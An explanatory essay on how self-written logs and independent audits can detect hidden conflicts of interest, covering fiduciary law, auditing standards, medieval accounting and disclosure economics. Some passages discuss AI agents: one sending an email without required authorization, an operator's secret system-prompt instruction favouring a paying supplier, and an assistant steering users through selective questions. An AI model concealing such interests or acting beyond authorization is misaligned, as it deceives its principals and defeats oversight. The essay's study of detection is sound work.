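# Self-generated logs and independent audits as ways to detect concealed misconduct by human and AI agents

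## What logs, accounts and audits record, and what a hidden conflict of interest is

Self-generated logs and independent audits are two ways to find out what someone has done on another's behalf. A self-generated log is a record of work written by whoever did it, or by systems they control. Examples include a trustee's accounts, an employee's purchase ledger, and the file in which a program stores each step it takes. An independent audit is an examination of conduct or accounts by someone whom those being examined cannot control or reward.

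Logs and audits exist because people entrust their affairs to others whom they cannot watch. A pensioner leaves savings with an adviser. A court puts a guardian in charge of a child's inheritance. A company lets an employee, or more recently an AI agent, choose its suppliers. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Whoever does the work usually also writes the record of it. It is unclear whether such a record can reveal an interest its author wants to hide, or whether an outside examiner who visits once a year is any more likely to find it.

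### Principals, fiduciaries and conflicts of interest

The person or body for whom someone acts is the principal. The one whose conduct is in question, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, is the actor. (Lawyers say "agent", which gets confusing once AI agents come in.)

Some actors are fiduciaries, meaning that they have undertaken to act for someone else with single-minded loyalty. The UK Supreme Court set out the English law on fiduciaries thoroughly in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), a ruling on commissions that lenders had paid to car dealers. Trustees, company directors and solicitors are fiduciaries, and so are many agents. An employee can be a fiduciary for only part of the job. Fiduciaries must not put themselves where their own interest might conflict with the principal's (the no-conflict rule) or gain personally from their position (the no-profit rule).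 The principal can waive either rule, but only by consenting after full disclosure of the material facts.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which an actor has an interest that could pull its decisions away from the principal's interest. It can exist even when every decision turns out fine. Self-dealing is an act in which the actor uses a position of trust to make transactions that benefit itself, as when a trustee sells the trust's house to himself. Self-dealing tends to leave entries in a ledger, but a conflict of interest often doesn't, which makes it harder to detect.

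The UK Supreme Court retells an old case in which a tobacco supplier for years paid the buyers at a firm called Hovenden 2.5% of each invoice, £700 in all on purchases of £28,000. The jury found that the prices were not excessive, so anyone who had checked them against the market would have found nothing wrong. The Court of Appeal still let Hovenden recover the £700, reasoning that a seller who could afford to give away £700 would have sold for £700 less.

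People who are not fiduciaries can also have hidden interests. In the three cases covered by the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the court held that car dealers owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because dealer, lender and customer were each plainly pursuing their own interests. Yet in one case, the undisclosed commission was 55% of the total charge for credit, and the customer's paperwork referred to a "select panel of lenders" when one lender had first refusal. The court found that lender's relationship with the customer unfair under consumer credit law. The question of what records can reveal therefore extends beyond fiduciaries, although fiduciaries also have a legal duty to account.

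### Firm X

Suppose a purchasing agent, human or software, buys parts for a company. Ten times a year it pays £12,000 to a supplier, Firm X, for goods worth £10,000. Over the year the company spends £120,000 and gets £100,000 worth of parts. Firm X secretly hands the £20,000 difference to the purchasing agent. (Software has no pocket, so in that version the money goes to whoever runs it.)

A similar case occurred at the Salford gasworks in the nineteenth century. The manager, Hunter, advised on tenders for coal. A coal merchant promised him a shilling a ton on every tender that he recommended and Salford accepted, and added the shilling to the tender prices. Lord Esher, one of the appeal judges, called the price in the tender "a false figure", but it was correct for bookkeeping purposes because Salford paid it.

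The purchasing agent's log entry, "paid Firm X £12,000", is also true. The payee and the amount are right, and the goods arrived. But the entry doesn't record who profits from Firm X or what rival suppliers would have charged, the two facts that make the payment misconduct.

### Three ways a record can fail

The simplest failure is a false entry. Say the company wants three quotes for every order, and the purchasing agent logs "three quotes obtained, Firm X cheapest" without having asked anybody. The entry fails the test of what auditors call occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened. An auditor tests for occurrence by starting from the entry and looking for evidence of the event, in this case by asking Firm X's two rivals whether they gave quotes.

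A missing entry is harder to detect. If a rival emails an offer at £10,000 and the purchasing agent deletes the email and logs nothing, the log is incomplete, and an auditor who checks its entries one by one will not find the omission. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Accountants have long had the same difficulty with unrecorded debts. According to the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), a British auditing standard on evidence, testing recorded debts does not reveal unrecorded ones. The auditor has to start with other evidence, such as suppliers' statements or later payments, and check it against the books.

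An entry can also be true but omit the fact that matters, and such an entry passes both tests. The ten payments match whether the log is checked against the bank records or the bank records against the log. Coverage, the share of relevant events and facts that a record contains, is ten out of ten for payments and zero for ownership and market price.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) makes the same distinction with the phrase "Integrity is not coverage". Integrity concerns who could have altered a record, while coverage concerns what the record is about. In the paper's example, a measuring tool cuts off a web response at its size limit, and a digital fingerprint is computed over the part that remains. The fingerprint is correct, but it is evidence about only the first part of the response. The provider whose data the paper cites had to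 set aside 82 of 3,413 addresses because the readings might have been partial. A tamper-evident log, built so that later changes show, would have the same weakness with Firm X, because it would preserve the ten true entries without covering anything else.

A fact from another source exposes the scheme. A company register might list the purchasing agent's husband as the owner of Firm X, or a rival might quote £10,000 for the same parts. In a case like Hovenden's, where prices were at the market level, a rival's quote would not help, and only the secret payment or the relationship behind it would show the conflict.

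The company could add a field to the log that reads "Do you or anyone close to you profit from this supplier?" The answer would be a self-report, a statement in which the actor says whether it has a conflict or broke a rule. An actor who is already taking £20,000 a year in secret can type "no". The field still helps, because that answer puts a false entry in a log that would otherwise have left the conflict out, and someone with access to an outside record can catch it.

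The log still has some use without the field. A careful reader could spot ten orders in a row to one supplier with no sign of a rival bid. That pattern would justify suspicion and a phone call, but it would not show a conflict, since many honest buyers stick with a supplier they know.

### Who writes the record

So a good deal depends on where a record comes from. For Firm X there are four places to look.

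The weakest evidence is the actor's own narrative, such as a memo reading "chose Firm X for reliable delivery". Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it could withstand, and they give an AI agent's own narrative a 0.

The next type of record is a machine log held by the actor's operator, the company or person that runs an AI agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes such a log as a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs, ideally with separate logs for the model and for each piece of software around it. The part that contains the agent's messages, actions and results is usually called a transcript. The nearest equivalent for a human buyer is the company's purchasing system. This log scores 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale because the operator can rewrite it, although the agent cannot.

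An outside record is one kept by someone the actor does not control, such as a bank or a public register. Auditors can also gather evidence first-hand, by counting parts in the warehouse or asking a rival for a price. The Financial Reporting Council treats evidence from independent outside sources as generally more reliable, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as better than indirect evidence. But it warns that an outside source may be poorly informed, and that watching a procedure provides evidence only about the moment of watching, when people may behave differently because they are being observed.

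A record kept outside the company does not help expose a scheme if an accomplice wrote it. Firm X keeps its own books, and an auditor could write to Firm X to confirm what the company paid. The reply would be accurate but would not reveal the scheme. The auditor could also ask about a side agreement, which the British standard mentions as a proper use of such letters, but Firm X is part of the scheme and has good reason to lie.

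Zhao works through a case that shows what logs from two other systems can add to an agent's own log. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its own log contains a confirmation from a user in the chat window, which looks like approval when read alone. The mail gateway's log confirms the delivery. But the firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorization server, and that server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for this email. This one exception is enough to disprove the firm's claim about every email.

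Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and did not run an agent, so it illustrates a method but provides no measurements. The firm's own IT and identity teams export the two independent logs, so the firm controls these logs even though the agent does not. If the firm itself were under suspicion, all three records would come from the suspected party.

The actor's log and the independent audit overlap heavily. The Financial Reporting Council defines audit evidence as including the accounting records underlying the financial statements and information from other sources. *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), the counterpart from the Irish regulator IAASA, has the same wording. Most audits start from the actor's books. The auditor checks that the books add up and agree with the financial statements, and must also consider whether the information is accurate and complete enough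 to use.

An audit can therefore be fully independent and still consist mostly of reading what the actor wrote. An auditor who only matches ten Firm X invoices to ten payments learns nothing about the conflict of interest, but looking up who owns Firm X may reveal it. Comparisons between logs and audits therefore depend on what such outside checks reveal and how often auditors make them.

### Detection, false alarms and timing

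Each of these channels has a detection rate, which is the share of misconduct it finds, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. Judging a channel requires both rates, because one that flags every case has a perfect detection rate but also flags every innocent case.

Suppose a large group employs 1,000 purchasing agents and 20 of them take kickbacks. Software checks their logs and flags anyone who keeps ordering from one supplier without fresh quotes. It flags 16 of the 20, a detection rate of 80%, and 49 of the 980 honest agents, a false-positive rate of 5%. Only about one in four of the 65 people it flags has done anything wrong. When misconduct is rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags false. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want audit reports to give the false-positive rate beside the detection rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's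 performance.

Timing is a separate matter. A log can record continuously, while an audit typically comes round at intervals and often looks at a sample. Say the purchasing agent handles 200 invoices a year, ten of them from Firm X, and the auditor draws 20 at random. The chance that at least one Firm X invoice is among them is

$$1-\binom{190}{20}\Big/\binom{200}{20}\approx 0.66.$$

The continuous log contains all ten Firm X invoices, while the audit has only a 0.66 chance of examining one. Because the invoices look normal, examining one isn't enough to reveal the overcharge. But if the auditor asks a rival for a price on every invoice in the sample, a 20% overcharge will probably stand out. With that check, the audit is more useful than the log, which has all ten entries but doesn't show the overcharge.

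Even a complete log also helps detect misconduct only if someone or something reads it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe audit departments that now use their own AI agents to test whole populations of transactions. These agents can check everything that was recorded, but they can't recover facts that never were. Continuous recording clearly helps preserve information. The Financial Reporting Council warns that some electronic information may be irretrievable after a while, so an auditor who arrives in December may need to have asked someone in the spring to keep it.

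### When the hidden interest is the operator's

A human buyer receives the £20,000. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent is AI software the company rents from an operator, and Firm X pays the operator £2,000 for each order. The AI agent gains nothing. It has an instruction to prefer Firm X where possible, but may have no information about the payment.

Such an instruction would normally sit in the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before the user's messages. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions that conflict with the user's would violate the duty of loyalty in agency law. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), however, fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, which could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on the developer instead,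 and holds, much as the judges did for Hovenden, that a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty whether or not harm follows. English courts might be less willing to find such a duty, since on the reasoning in *Hopcraft* a business with an obvious stake in the sale rarely undertakes to put its own interests aside. The conflict of interest would exist even if the courts found no duty.

A hidden conflict of interest can also influence a recommendation without visible favouritism. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant whose platform profits from one product. The assistant asks the user about the feature on which that product excels, but not about a feature the user cares about more. The user answers truthfully, and the recommendation follows from the answer. In a synthetic test, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit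 instruction to steer the user through questions did. This is evidence that the method can work when an assistant is told to use it, but not that deployed shops use it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that a response can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user towards commercially favoured actions. For Firm X, the software might ask the company whether next-day delivery matters, because Firm X offers it, and never ask about price. Every entry in the transcript would then be true, but the important fact would be missing.

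The operator usually holds that transcript. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that, for systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control. So an auditor who wants to read the system prompt may have to request it from the party Firm X is paying.

Many operators rent the underlying model from a vendor, which may hold another copy of the operator's instructions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes in its system model that the vendor logs the input and output of each call and the account behind it, and keeps the log for a limited time. A system prompt sent with the call would be part of that input, so the log would give an auditor an outside record of the instructions if the auditor could get access before it expired. The log would still contain no trace of the £2,000, because the payment from Firm X to the operator doesn't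 pass through the model.

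## Fiduciary law and auditing standards on the actor's own accounts

English officials and judges have dealt with self-written accounts for about nine centuries. *Lord Eldon Redux* (Licht, 2017) traces the fiduciary's duty to account back to the royal Exchequer, which Henry I's chancellor, Roger of Salisbury, had running by the end of 1110. Roger built it to collect money for a royal dowry, but British administrators still used its bookkeeping method in the nineteenth century.

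### Sheriffs, reeves and their accounts

The method was called charge and discharge. Twice a year a sheriff came before the Exchequer, where officials added up everything he ought to have collected, including rents from royal manors, payments from towns, court fines and whatever he still owed from last time. This total was his charge, and they laid it out in coins on a large table with a chequered cloth. The sheriff then had to clear the table. For each payment he had already made or expense the king had authorised, he produced a written order or a tally (a notched stick used as a receipt), and an official removed the matching coins.

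If the charge was £100 and the sheriff could document only £90, he owed the other £10 himself. Nobody had to prove that he had stolen it rather than lost it, or spent it honestly and mislaid the receipt.

This worked because the sheriff didn't write the charge. Officials had fixed the rents in advance, often from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of the country, and they could check the fines afterwards, so the king had a record of what he was owed that didn't depend on the sheriff. But fixed rents also let a sheriff keep whatever he could extract above them. Some men paid to get the office, and the Exchequer never learned what the manors really earned.

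From around 1200, as grain prices rose, many landlords stopped letting their manors for a fixed rent and began farming them directly for profit. A salaried bailiff ran the manor with a reeve, a peasant elected by his fellow tenants. The charge now had to include sales of grain and livestock, and only the bailiff and the reeve knew what had been sold and for how much. When Henry III's council tried direct farming on some royal manors in 1236, the clerks left the amount due blank in the account for the man who owed it to supply.

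Robert Carpenter, who wrote a treatise in the 1260s that included instructions for embezzlers, explained how a reeve could hide theft in the normal variation of a flock. On a manor with 150 breeding ewes, some will be barren, some will miscarry, and a few maiden ewes will have lambs. So the reeve reports nine barren ewes when there were six, and five lambs from maiden ewes when there were ten. Carpenter calculated that a handful of such changes would leave the reeve with twelve lambs or twelve skins. Each false figure could have come from a normal year, so an auditor who wasn't there for the lambing has little evidence of the theft.

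Landlords responded by setting targets, such as a multiple of the seed sown, and making the reeve pay any shortfall he couldn't explain convincingly. They also sent travelling auditors who knew farming well. Stewards questioned juries of villagers about how the reeve was running the manor, and later landlords (perhaps earlier ones too) employed spies. A villager or a spy might have seen the extra lambs. The targets were cruder, because the lord still didn't know what had happened and simply charged the loss to the reeve, even an honest one who had had a bad year.

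The king's own experiment ended in 1240. The manors had become more productive, but the Exchequer couldn't cope with auditing them from afar and went back to fixed sums. Licht takes this as evidence that an owner can leave an open-ended business to a manager only if the manager has to disclose everything.

For Firm X, the equivalent of a target would be a standard price for each part. A company that knew the parts should cost £10,000 could disallow the other £2,000 of every payment unless the purchasing agent could justify it, even if the company didn't know about the kickback. But it would have to get the standard price from someone other than the purchasing agent, and an honest agent who had to pay more during a shortage would have to justify the extra just as a crooked one would.

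By the end of the twelfth century, lords could sue a bailiff who refused to account. The court first declared that the defendant was the plaintiff's bailiff. Professional auditors then took the account, requiring the bailiff to justify each item, and the court enforced the balance as a debt. From 1259 the auditors could have the sheriff imprison a bailiff who would not cooperate. Over the following centuries, Parliament and the courts extended the duty to guardians, partners, trustees and company directors. Licht finds that the duty's logic has changed very little since the early 1200s.

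### Lord Eldon's reason for strictness

Accounts record what a steward or trustee did with the property, but they are poor evidence of what he knew. The *Seneschaucy*, a medieval handbook on running estates, avoided this problem by telling stewards, bailiffs and reeves not to buy anything in their care, even at full price. About five centuries later, Lord Eldon, who presided over the English court that supervised trusts as Lord Chancellor, gave the classic argument for such a rule.

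*Ex parte Lacey* (1802) concerned a trustee who had bought trust property for himself. Eldon reasoned that the law must assume such a trustee has learned everything a trustee could about the property, and that the court can never be sure he passed it on to the beneficiary, the person for whom he holds the property. A year later, in *Ex parte James*, he said that "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth" in most such cases.

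A trustee might sell the trust's farm to himself for £5,000, the figure two honest valuers gave him, after hearing over dinner that a canal company wants the land. His accounts would contain the valuations and the payment, both genuine. Only he and his dinner companion would know about the conversation that makes the sale unfair, because no record of it exists. Eldon addressed this problem by letting the beneficiary undo such a purchase whatever the price.

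Licht restates the problem in the terms of modern economics. Some information is merely costly, so anyone who spends enough time or money can get it. Some is unobservable, meaning the principal cannot see it, often because the principal hired the actor for a skill the principal lacks. Some is unverifiable, meaning the principal may know it but cannot prove it to a judge. The ownership of Firm X is probably just costly information, since a search of the company register might settle it. The email with the £10,000 offer, which the purchasing agent deleted, is close to unobservable for her employer. If a rival had made the same offer by telephone and later told the company, the offer would be unverifiable, because the company would have only the rival's testimony to set against hers in court.

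### How a trust accounting works today

A beneficiary can see a trustee's accounts without accusing the trustee of anything. Licht quotes Lord Millett's judgment in *Hall v Libertarian Investments*, a 2013 Hong Kong appeal, that a beneficiary or principal can demand an account as of right from a trustee and from most other fiduciaries. English lawyers call the routine version an account in common form. Licht conjectures that it descends from the bailiff's regular reckoning.

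American trustees once had to give beneficiaries information only on request, unless the trustee had a conflict of interest. Langbein (2005) writes in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that the Uniform Trust Code of 2000, a model statute for US states, made trustees responsible for keeping beneficiaries reasonably informed. Under the Code, the trustee must also report at least once a year on the trust's property, debts, receipts and payments, including the trustee's own pay, and must list the assets, with their market values where feasible. Generally, only a beneficiary, or someone suing on a beneficiary's behalf, can enforce a private trust if the trustee does wrong. The state's attorney general usually enforces charitable trusts.

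Once the trustee provides the account, the beneficiary can challenge it in two ways. One is to falsify an entry, which means asking the court to disallow a payment that the trustee had no authority to make, so that the trustee must restore the money. The other is to surcharge the account, which means asking the court to add something that should be there, such as property that the trustee failed, in breach of duty, to obtain for the trust.

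Much like the sheriff, the trustee bears the burden of justifying the spending and is personally liable for any unsupported payment. Langbein cites a standard treatise for the rule that courts resolve all doubts against a trustee who has failed to keep proper accounts.

If a trustee had made the ten payments to Firm X, the beneficiaries could demand that she justify them, and she would produce a genuine invoice and delivery note for each. They could also surcharge the account with the £20,000, because a fiduciary who takes a secret commission has to hand it over. But they can only do that if they know or suspect that the commission exists. The strict burden of proof on recorded spending does little to expose income that nobody else knows about, which was also the problem for the lord with the blank space in his account.

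The rule about missing records has a similar weakness, because a judge can draw conclusions only from a visible gap. If the trustee's ledger skips from March to June, the court can assume the worst about April and May. The Firm X entries leave no gap, so a trustee who is taking kickbacks is better off keeping complete records.

Licht points out that when a court takes an account, its officer may make "a roaming inquiry" into what the trustee should have received. In ordinary litigation, by contrast, judges dislike "fishing expeditions", in which one side demands documents in the hope that something will turn up. A roaming inquiry could reach the trustee's bank statements and the £20,000, but only if a beneficiary cares enough to go to court.

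### Should a court ask whether the deal was fair?

American trust law turned Eldon's worry into the "no further inquiry" rule. If a trustee makes a deal with trust property on her own account, the beneficiary can let it stand or cancel it, and the court will not ask whether the price was fair or the trustee meant well. The trustee is safe only if the person who set up the trust authorised the conflict, the beneficiaries consented, a court approved the deal in advance, or one of a growing number of statutory exceptions applies. English courts also remain fairly strict. i-law's *Caldicott and Others v Richards and Another [2020] EWHC 767 (Ch)*, a note on a sale of trust shares to one of the trustees, describes the court as relatively rigorous where not all the beneficiaries had given informed consent.

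Langbein wants to soften the rule. He would still presume that a conflicted deal is invalid, but would let the trustee rebut the presumption by proving she acted prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

Langbein argues, in part, that the present rule punishes trustees who have done no harm. In *Will of Gleeson* (Illinois, 1955), a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her tenant farmer, Colbrook, was also her trustee, and he renewed his own lease for the year on the ground that a good replacement would be hard to find at such short notice. He told two of the beneficiaries beforehand, and the trust lost nothing. The court still made him hand over his profits from the crop. As Langbein reads it, the rule would have required Colbrook to leave the land unused.

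Langbein's other argument concerns concealment. In Eldon's day the Court of Chancery was very bad at finding facts. Lawyers could question a witness only once, using written questions drafted before they heard any answers, so there was no cross-examination in the modern sense. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor also heard cases with very little help from other judges. Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless Chancery suit. Modern courts can order a trustee to hand over documents and can watch her answer questions under oath.

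Record-keeping has improved too. In a bank's trust department, account officers, investment officers and review committees all have to write records for one another, and computers have made those records cheap to keep. Langbein thinks this "paper trail" strongly deters misconduct. He adds that trustees now have to disclose far more than they once did, and sooner.

He acknowledges that records a bank designs for its regular business will not catch every irregularity, and that amateur trustees, who may be relatives or family friends, have improved less than professionals. His argument rests on what a sensible trustee would expect to happen if she cheated, and he doesn't show that fraud has fallen as records have improved.

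Langbein also doubts the logic of the concealment argument. He objects that because some trustees might hide wrongdoing, the law refuses to examine deals in which nobody hid anything. This objection is hard to answer as applied to Colbrook, but it is less convincing when the trustee decides how much the court sees.

Licht replies that better procedure makes discoverable information easier to obtain but doesn't help with unobservable and unverifiable facts. Cross-examination can't guarantee that the trustee with the canal tip will admit to it. Langbein's version partly answers this objection, because the trustee would have to prove that she had no inside knowledge about the land. Since that is very difficult to prove, he expects that a trustee who did have such knowledge would hesitate to buy. However, a confident liar might still buy the land.

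Leslie (2005), in *Trusting Trustees*, defends the strict rule against Langbein, who takes company law as his model. There, a director with a conflict must disclose it, and the other directors can approve the deal if it is fair to the company. Leslie objects that market forces, which arguably discipline company managers, put no significant pressure on trustees. Shareholders who distrust the management can sell their shares, but trust beneficiaries usually cannot sell their interest or dismiss the trustee without cause. She also argues that loyalty works best when it is a moral norm as well as a legal rule, and that Langbein's test would weaken the norm and increase opportunism, "at least at the margins".

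Leslie doubts that beneficiaries can monitor trustees either. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, gives a similar reason for the strict rule, which is that efforts to catch disloyal trustees tend to be expensive and late, and to come from people who lack information and experience. Langbein concedes much of this, including that some beneficiaries have too little at stake to sue and that others are unborn or incapacitated. He answers that beneficiaries also have to police careless investment, and in those cases courts do hear the trustee's defence. For beneficiaries who cannot protect themselves, he would rely on advance court approval, with someone appointed to represent them. A trustee who could have asked for approval and didn't would pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs, even if the trustee won.

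Nobody in this exchange measures how often trustees cheat under either rule, so Leslie's fear of more opportunism and Langbein's faith in paper trails are both predictions. Leslie does report, in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, that a decade of scandal, bad publicity and congressional hearings had failed to reduce conflicts of interest on nonprofit boards. This suggests that exposure alone is a weak deterrent, but it doesn't show whether a stricter rule would have worked better.

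### Firm X under both rules

Suppose that the purchasing agent is the trustee of a family business and that her husband owns Firm X, so that trust law clearly applies. The choice of rule makes little difference until somebody finds out about the husband, because the beneficiaries have no reason to cancel anything before then. Langbein's improved courts can order her to produce her bank statements, but only in a lawsuit, and nobody would sue over ten correct ledger entries. Record-keeping and disclosure could help earlier, but both depend on the trustee herself.

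Suppose the beneficiaries then learn of the husband's ownership. Under the strict rule, they can win on that fact alone, without showing that the parts were worth £10,000. Under Langbein's proposal, the trustee could argue that Firm X made good parts and delivered them on time, but she would have to prove that the deals were in the trust's best interest. If two rivals testified that they would have charged £10,000, she would lose.

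Custom-made parts would be a harder case, because they have no market price and her own file might be the best evidence of what the alternatives were. An entry such as "three quotes obtained, Firm X cheapest" would not help her under the strict rule, but it could be her main defence under Langbein's. His reform would therefore make a well-kept false log more useful, which is a reason to keep the strict rule for people who write their own evidence.

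Even so, the reform wouldn't do much for this trustee. Langbein would still require a trustee with a conflict to disclose the material facts in advance, and her secret arrangement with her husband's company fails that test however good her records are. The reform would instead help people like Colbrook, who have an open conflict and can show that they behaved well.

What the trustee loses if she is found out also matters under both rules. Langbein quotes the legal scholar Lionel Smith, who observes that a self-serving trustee knows she won't be caught every time. If she has an even chance of keeping £20,000 and otherwise only has to give it back, the scheme is worth £10,000 to her on average. The chance of discovery therefore matters at least as much as the rule the court applies afterwards.

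### How auditors look for hidden relationships

Unlike a court, an auditor investigates without waiting for a complaint. The main international rules on hidden relationships are in ISA 550, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on related parties. In the usual accounting definition, a company's related parties include its controlling owners, its directors and other key managers, their close families, and businesses that any of these people control.

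The auditor's search for related-party dealings starts with a self-report from management. The auditor asks management who the related parties are, how they are connected with the company, and what business the company did with them during the year. The auditor also asks management and other staff how the company identifies and approves such dealings.

The auditor then looks for signs that management's list is incomplete. ISA 550 requires the auditor to inspect confirmations from banks and lawyers and the minutes of shareholders' and directors' meetings. The auditor can also check shareholder registers, tax returns, conflict-of-interest declarations and life insurance policies, since a company presumably has some tie to a person whose life it insures. If the auditor finds a large transaction outside the company's normal business, the auditor must ask what it was for and whether a related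 party could be involved. If one is, the auditor reads the contract and considers whether any lack of a sensible business reason suggests fraud.

If the auditor finds a related party that management left out, the auditor must promptly tell the rest of the audit team and have management identify every transaction with that party and explain why the company's controls missed it. The auditor must also consider whether there are other undisclosed related parties. If the omission looks deliberate, the auditor must reassess how far to trust management's other answers. Management reports on itself again at the end of the audit, when it signs a statement that it has disclosed all the related parties it knows of.

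In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow AS 2410, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is similar, but more explicit that the auditor must test whether the company's list of related parties is accurate and complete, not just review the procedure for compiling it. The auditor must also ask the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, about its understanding of the company's relationships with these parties. The standard's warning signs include buying goods at well above or below market price, which would describe Firm X.

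Yet both standards could easily miss Firm X. An ordinary purchasing agent isn't a key manager, so her husband's company is not a related party of her employer in the accounting sense, and these rules don't require the auditor to look for it. If Firm X belongs to a stranger who pays her in secret, it wouldn't be a related party even if she were the finance director. The software version of the case wouldn't count either, because the operator that takes £2,000 an order from Firm X is just another supplier to the company.

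The standards would apply if she were the finance director and her husband owned the supplier. But when the auditor asked about related parties, she could leave him out. Ten orders for parts look like normal business, so they wouldn't trigger the questions about unusual transactions. The auditor might still find a shared surname in the company register or notice the high prices, but neither standard requires a register search and a market quote for every supplier. As with the trustee, the auditor would need luck or suspicion to find the relevant fact.

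### Which evidence auditors trust, and what they admit they can miss

The Financial Reporting Council's preference for outside and first-hand evidence is part of a longer ranking in the auditing standards. Auditors generally trust a company's internal records more when the company has effective controls over how staff prepare them. They also prefer documents to spoken statements, and originals to copies. The standards allow exceptions to all of these generalisations.

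Firm X's invoice places very high on this ranking because it is an original document from outside the company, even though an accomplice wrote it. Auditors may also treat a document as genuine unless they have a reason to doubt it, and they would have no reason to doubt a true invoice.

The standards acknowledge such limits. ISA 550 states that management may not know about every related party, and that these relationships create extra opportunities for collusion and concealment. ISA 240, the standard on fraud, notes that even a properly planned audit can miss a material misstatement, meaning one big enough to influence the people who rely on the accounts. The risk is higher for fraud than for honest mistakes because fraudsters forge documents, leave transactions out of the books and lie to the auditor, and it rises further when they collude.

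The international board issued a revised ISA 240 in 2025. It states the auditor's responsibilities for fraud more clearly, puts more weight on scepticism, and gives fuller instructions for what to do when an auditor suspects fraud. It also requires auditors of listed companies to say more about fraud in their published reports. The revision applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so the older version is still in force in October 2026. If a company's financial year is the calendar year, its 2027 accounts will be the first audited under the new standard.

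Both versions are about fraud that makes the financial statements materially wrong. A £20,000 loss would be immaterial at many companies, and the employer's accounts correctly report what it spent on parts. An auditor could follow the standards fully and correctly approve those accounts while the kickbacks continued.

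## Economic models of self-reporting and auditing

A purchasing agent who takes kickbacks has little obvious reason to admit it if courts and auditors are unlikely to find out. Since the late 1970s, economists have tried to model when such an agent would admit it anyway, and how much auditing that requires. Their models show what a calculating person would do under stated assumptions. They are not evidence of what people actually do, but they help to identify the conditions a principal must meet for a self-report to be useful.

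### When silence reveals bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can be as vague as he likes but can't lie, since a buyer can count the apples later and hold him to the label. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller gains nothing from vagueness, so he may as well write the true number.

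Grossman modeled a seller with a strong incentive to mislead, a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again. Even this seller discloses everything if buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds and can check his claims for free.

The same thing can happen with a conflict of interest. Suppose a company knows that its purchasing agent owns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of Firm X, each equally likely, and that she could print the shareholder list at no cost. The bigger the stake the company thinks she has, the fewer orders it lets her place. If the company treated silence as the average stake of 50%, an agent with 0 or 25% would do better by showing the list. Only agents with 50, 75 or 100% would then stay silent. Their average stake is 75%, so an agent with 50% would show the list too. That raises the average to 87.5%, so an agent with 75% would also show it. Only an agent who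 owns all of Firm X has nothing to gain by showing the list, so the company can infer her stake from her silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman has several facts about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misstate any. If the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. There is also an odd equilibrium where the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom dismisses it because a buyer would be foolish to ignore precise information. But an employer who files staff conflict-of-interest declarations without reading them behaves much like that buyer, and will probably get uninformative declarations.

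As Milgrom points out, the result also needs the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts. A shareholder list nearly makes this possible for Firm X's ownership, but no document lists all the money a person has received. An honest purchasing agent therefore can't prove that she takes no kickbacks, and her silence about them looks the same as a crooked agent's.

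A guarantee might help where proof is impossible. In another of Grossman's models, buyers can't check a car's quality but can see whether it breaks down, and they become suspicious of a seller who refuses to guarantee it against breakdowns. The purchasing agent could promise to pay the difference if a rival turns out to be cheaper than Firm X. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality. Rival prices can fall for reasons unrelated to the purchasing agent, so an honest agent might refuse the guarantee because she can't afford the risk.

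Milgrom also shows that when the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If the file on Firm X contains 40 facts and the purchasing agent's manager has time for five, he will read about fast delivery and low defect rates. He can infer that the other 35 facts are less flattering, but not that one of them is a marriage that creates a conflict of interest. A principal who relies on an AI agent's own summary is in the same position, because the full transcript can run to thousands of lines.

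### When there may be nothing to disclose

Company managers often have information, such as their own earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Grossman's reasoning implies that they should publish all of it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why they are reluctant to do so. One answer in his model is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or never had one. Milgrom had suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how many facts a seller knows, but had not pursued it.

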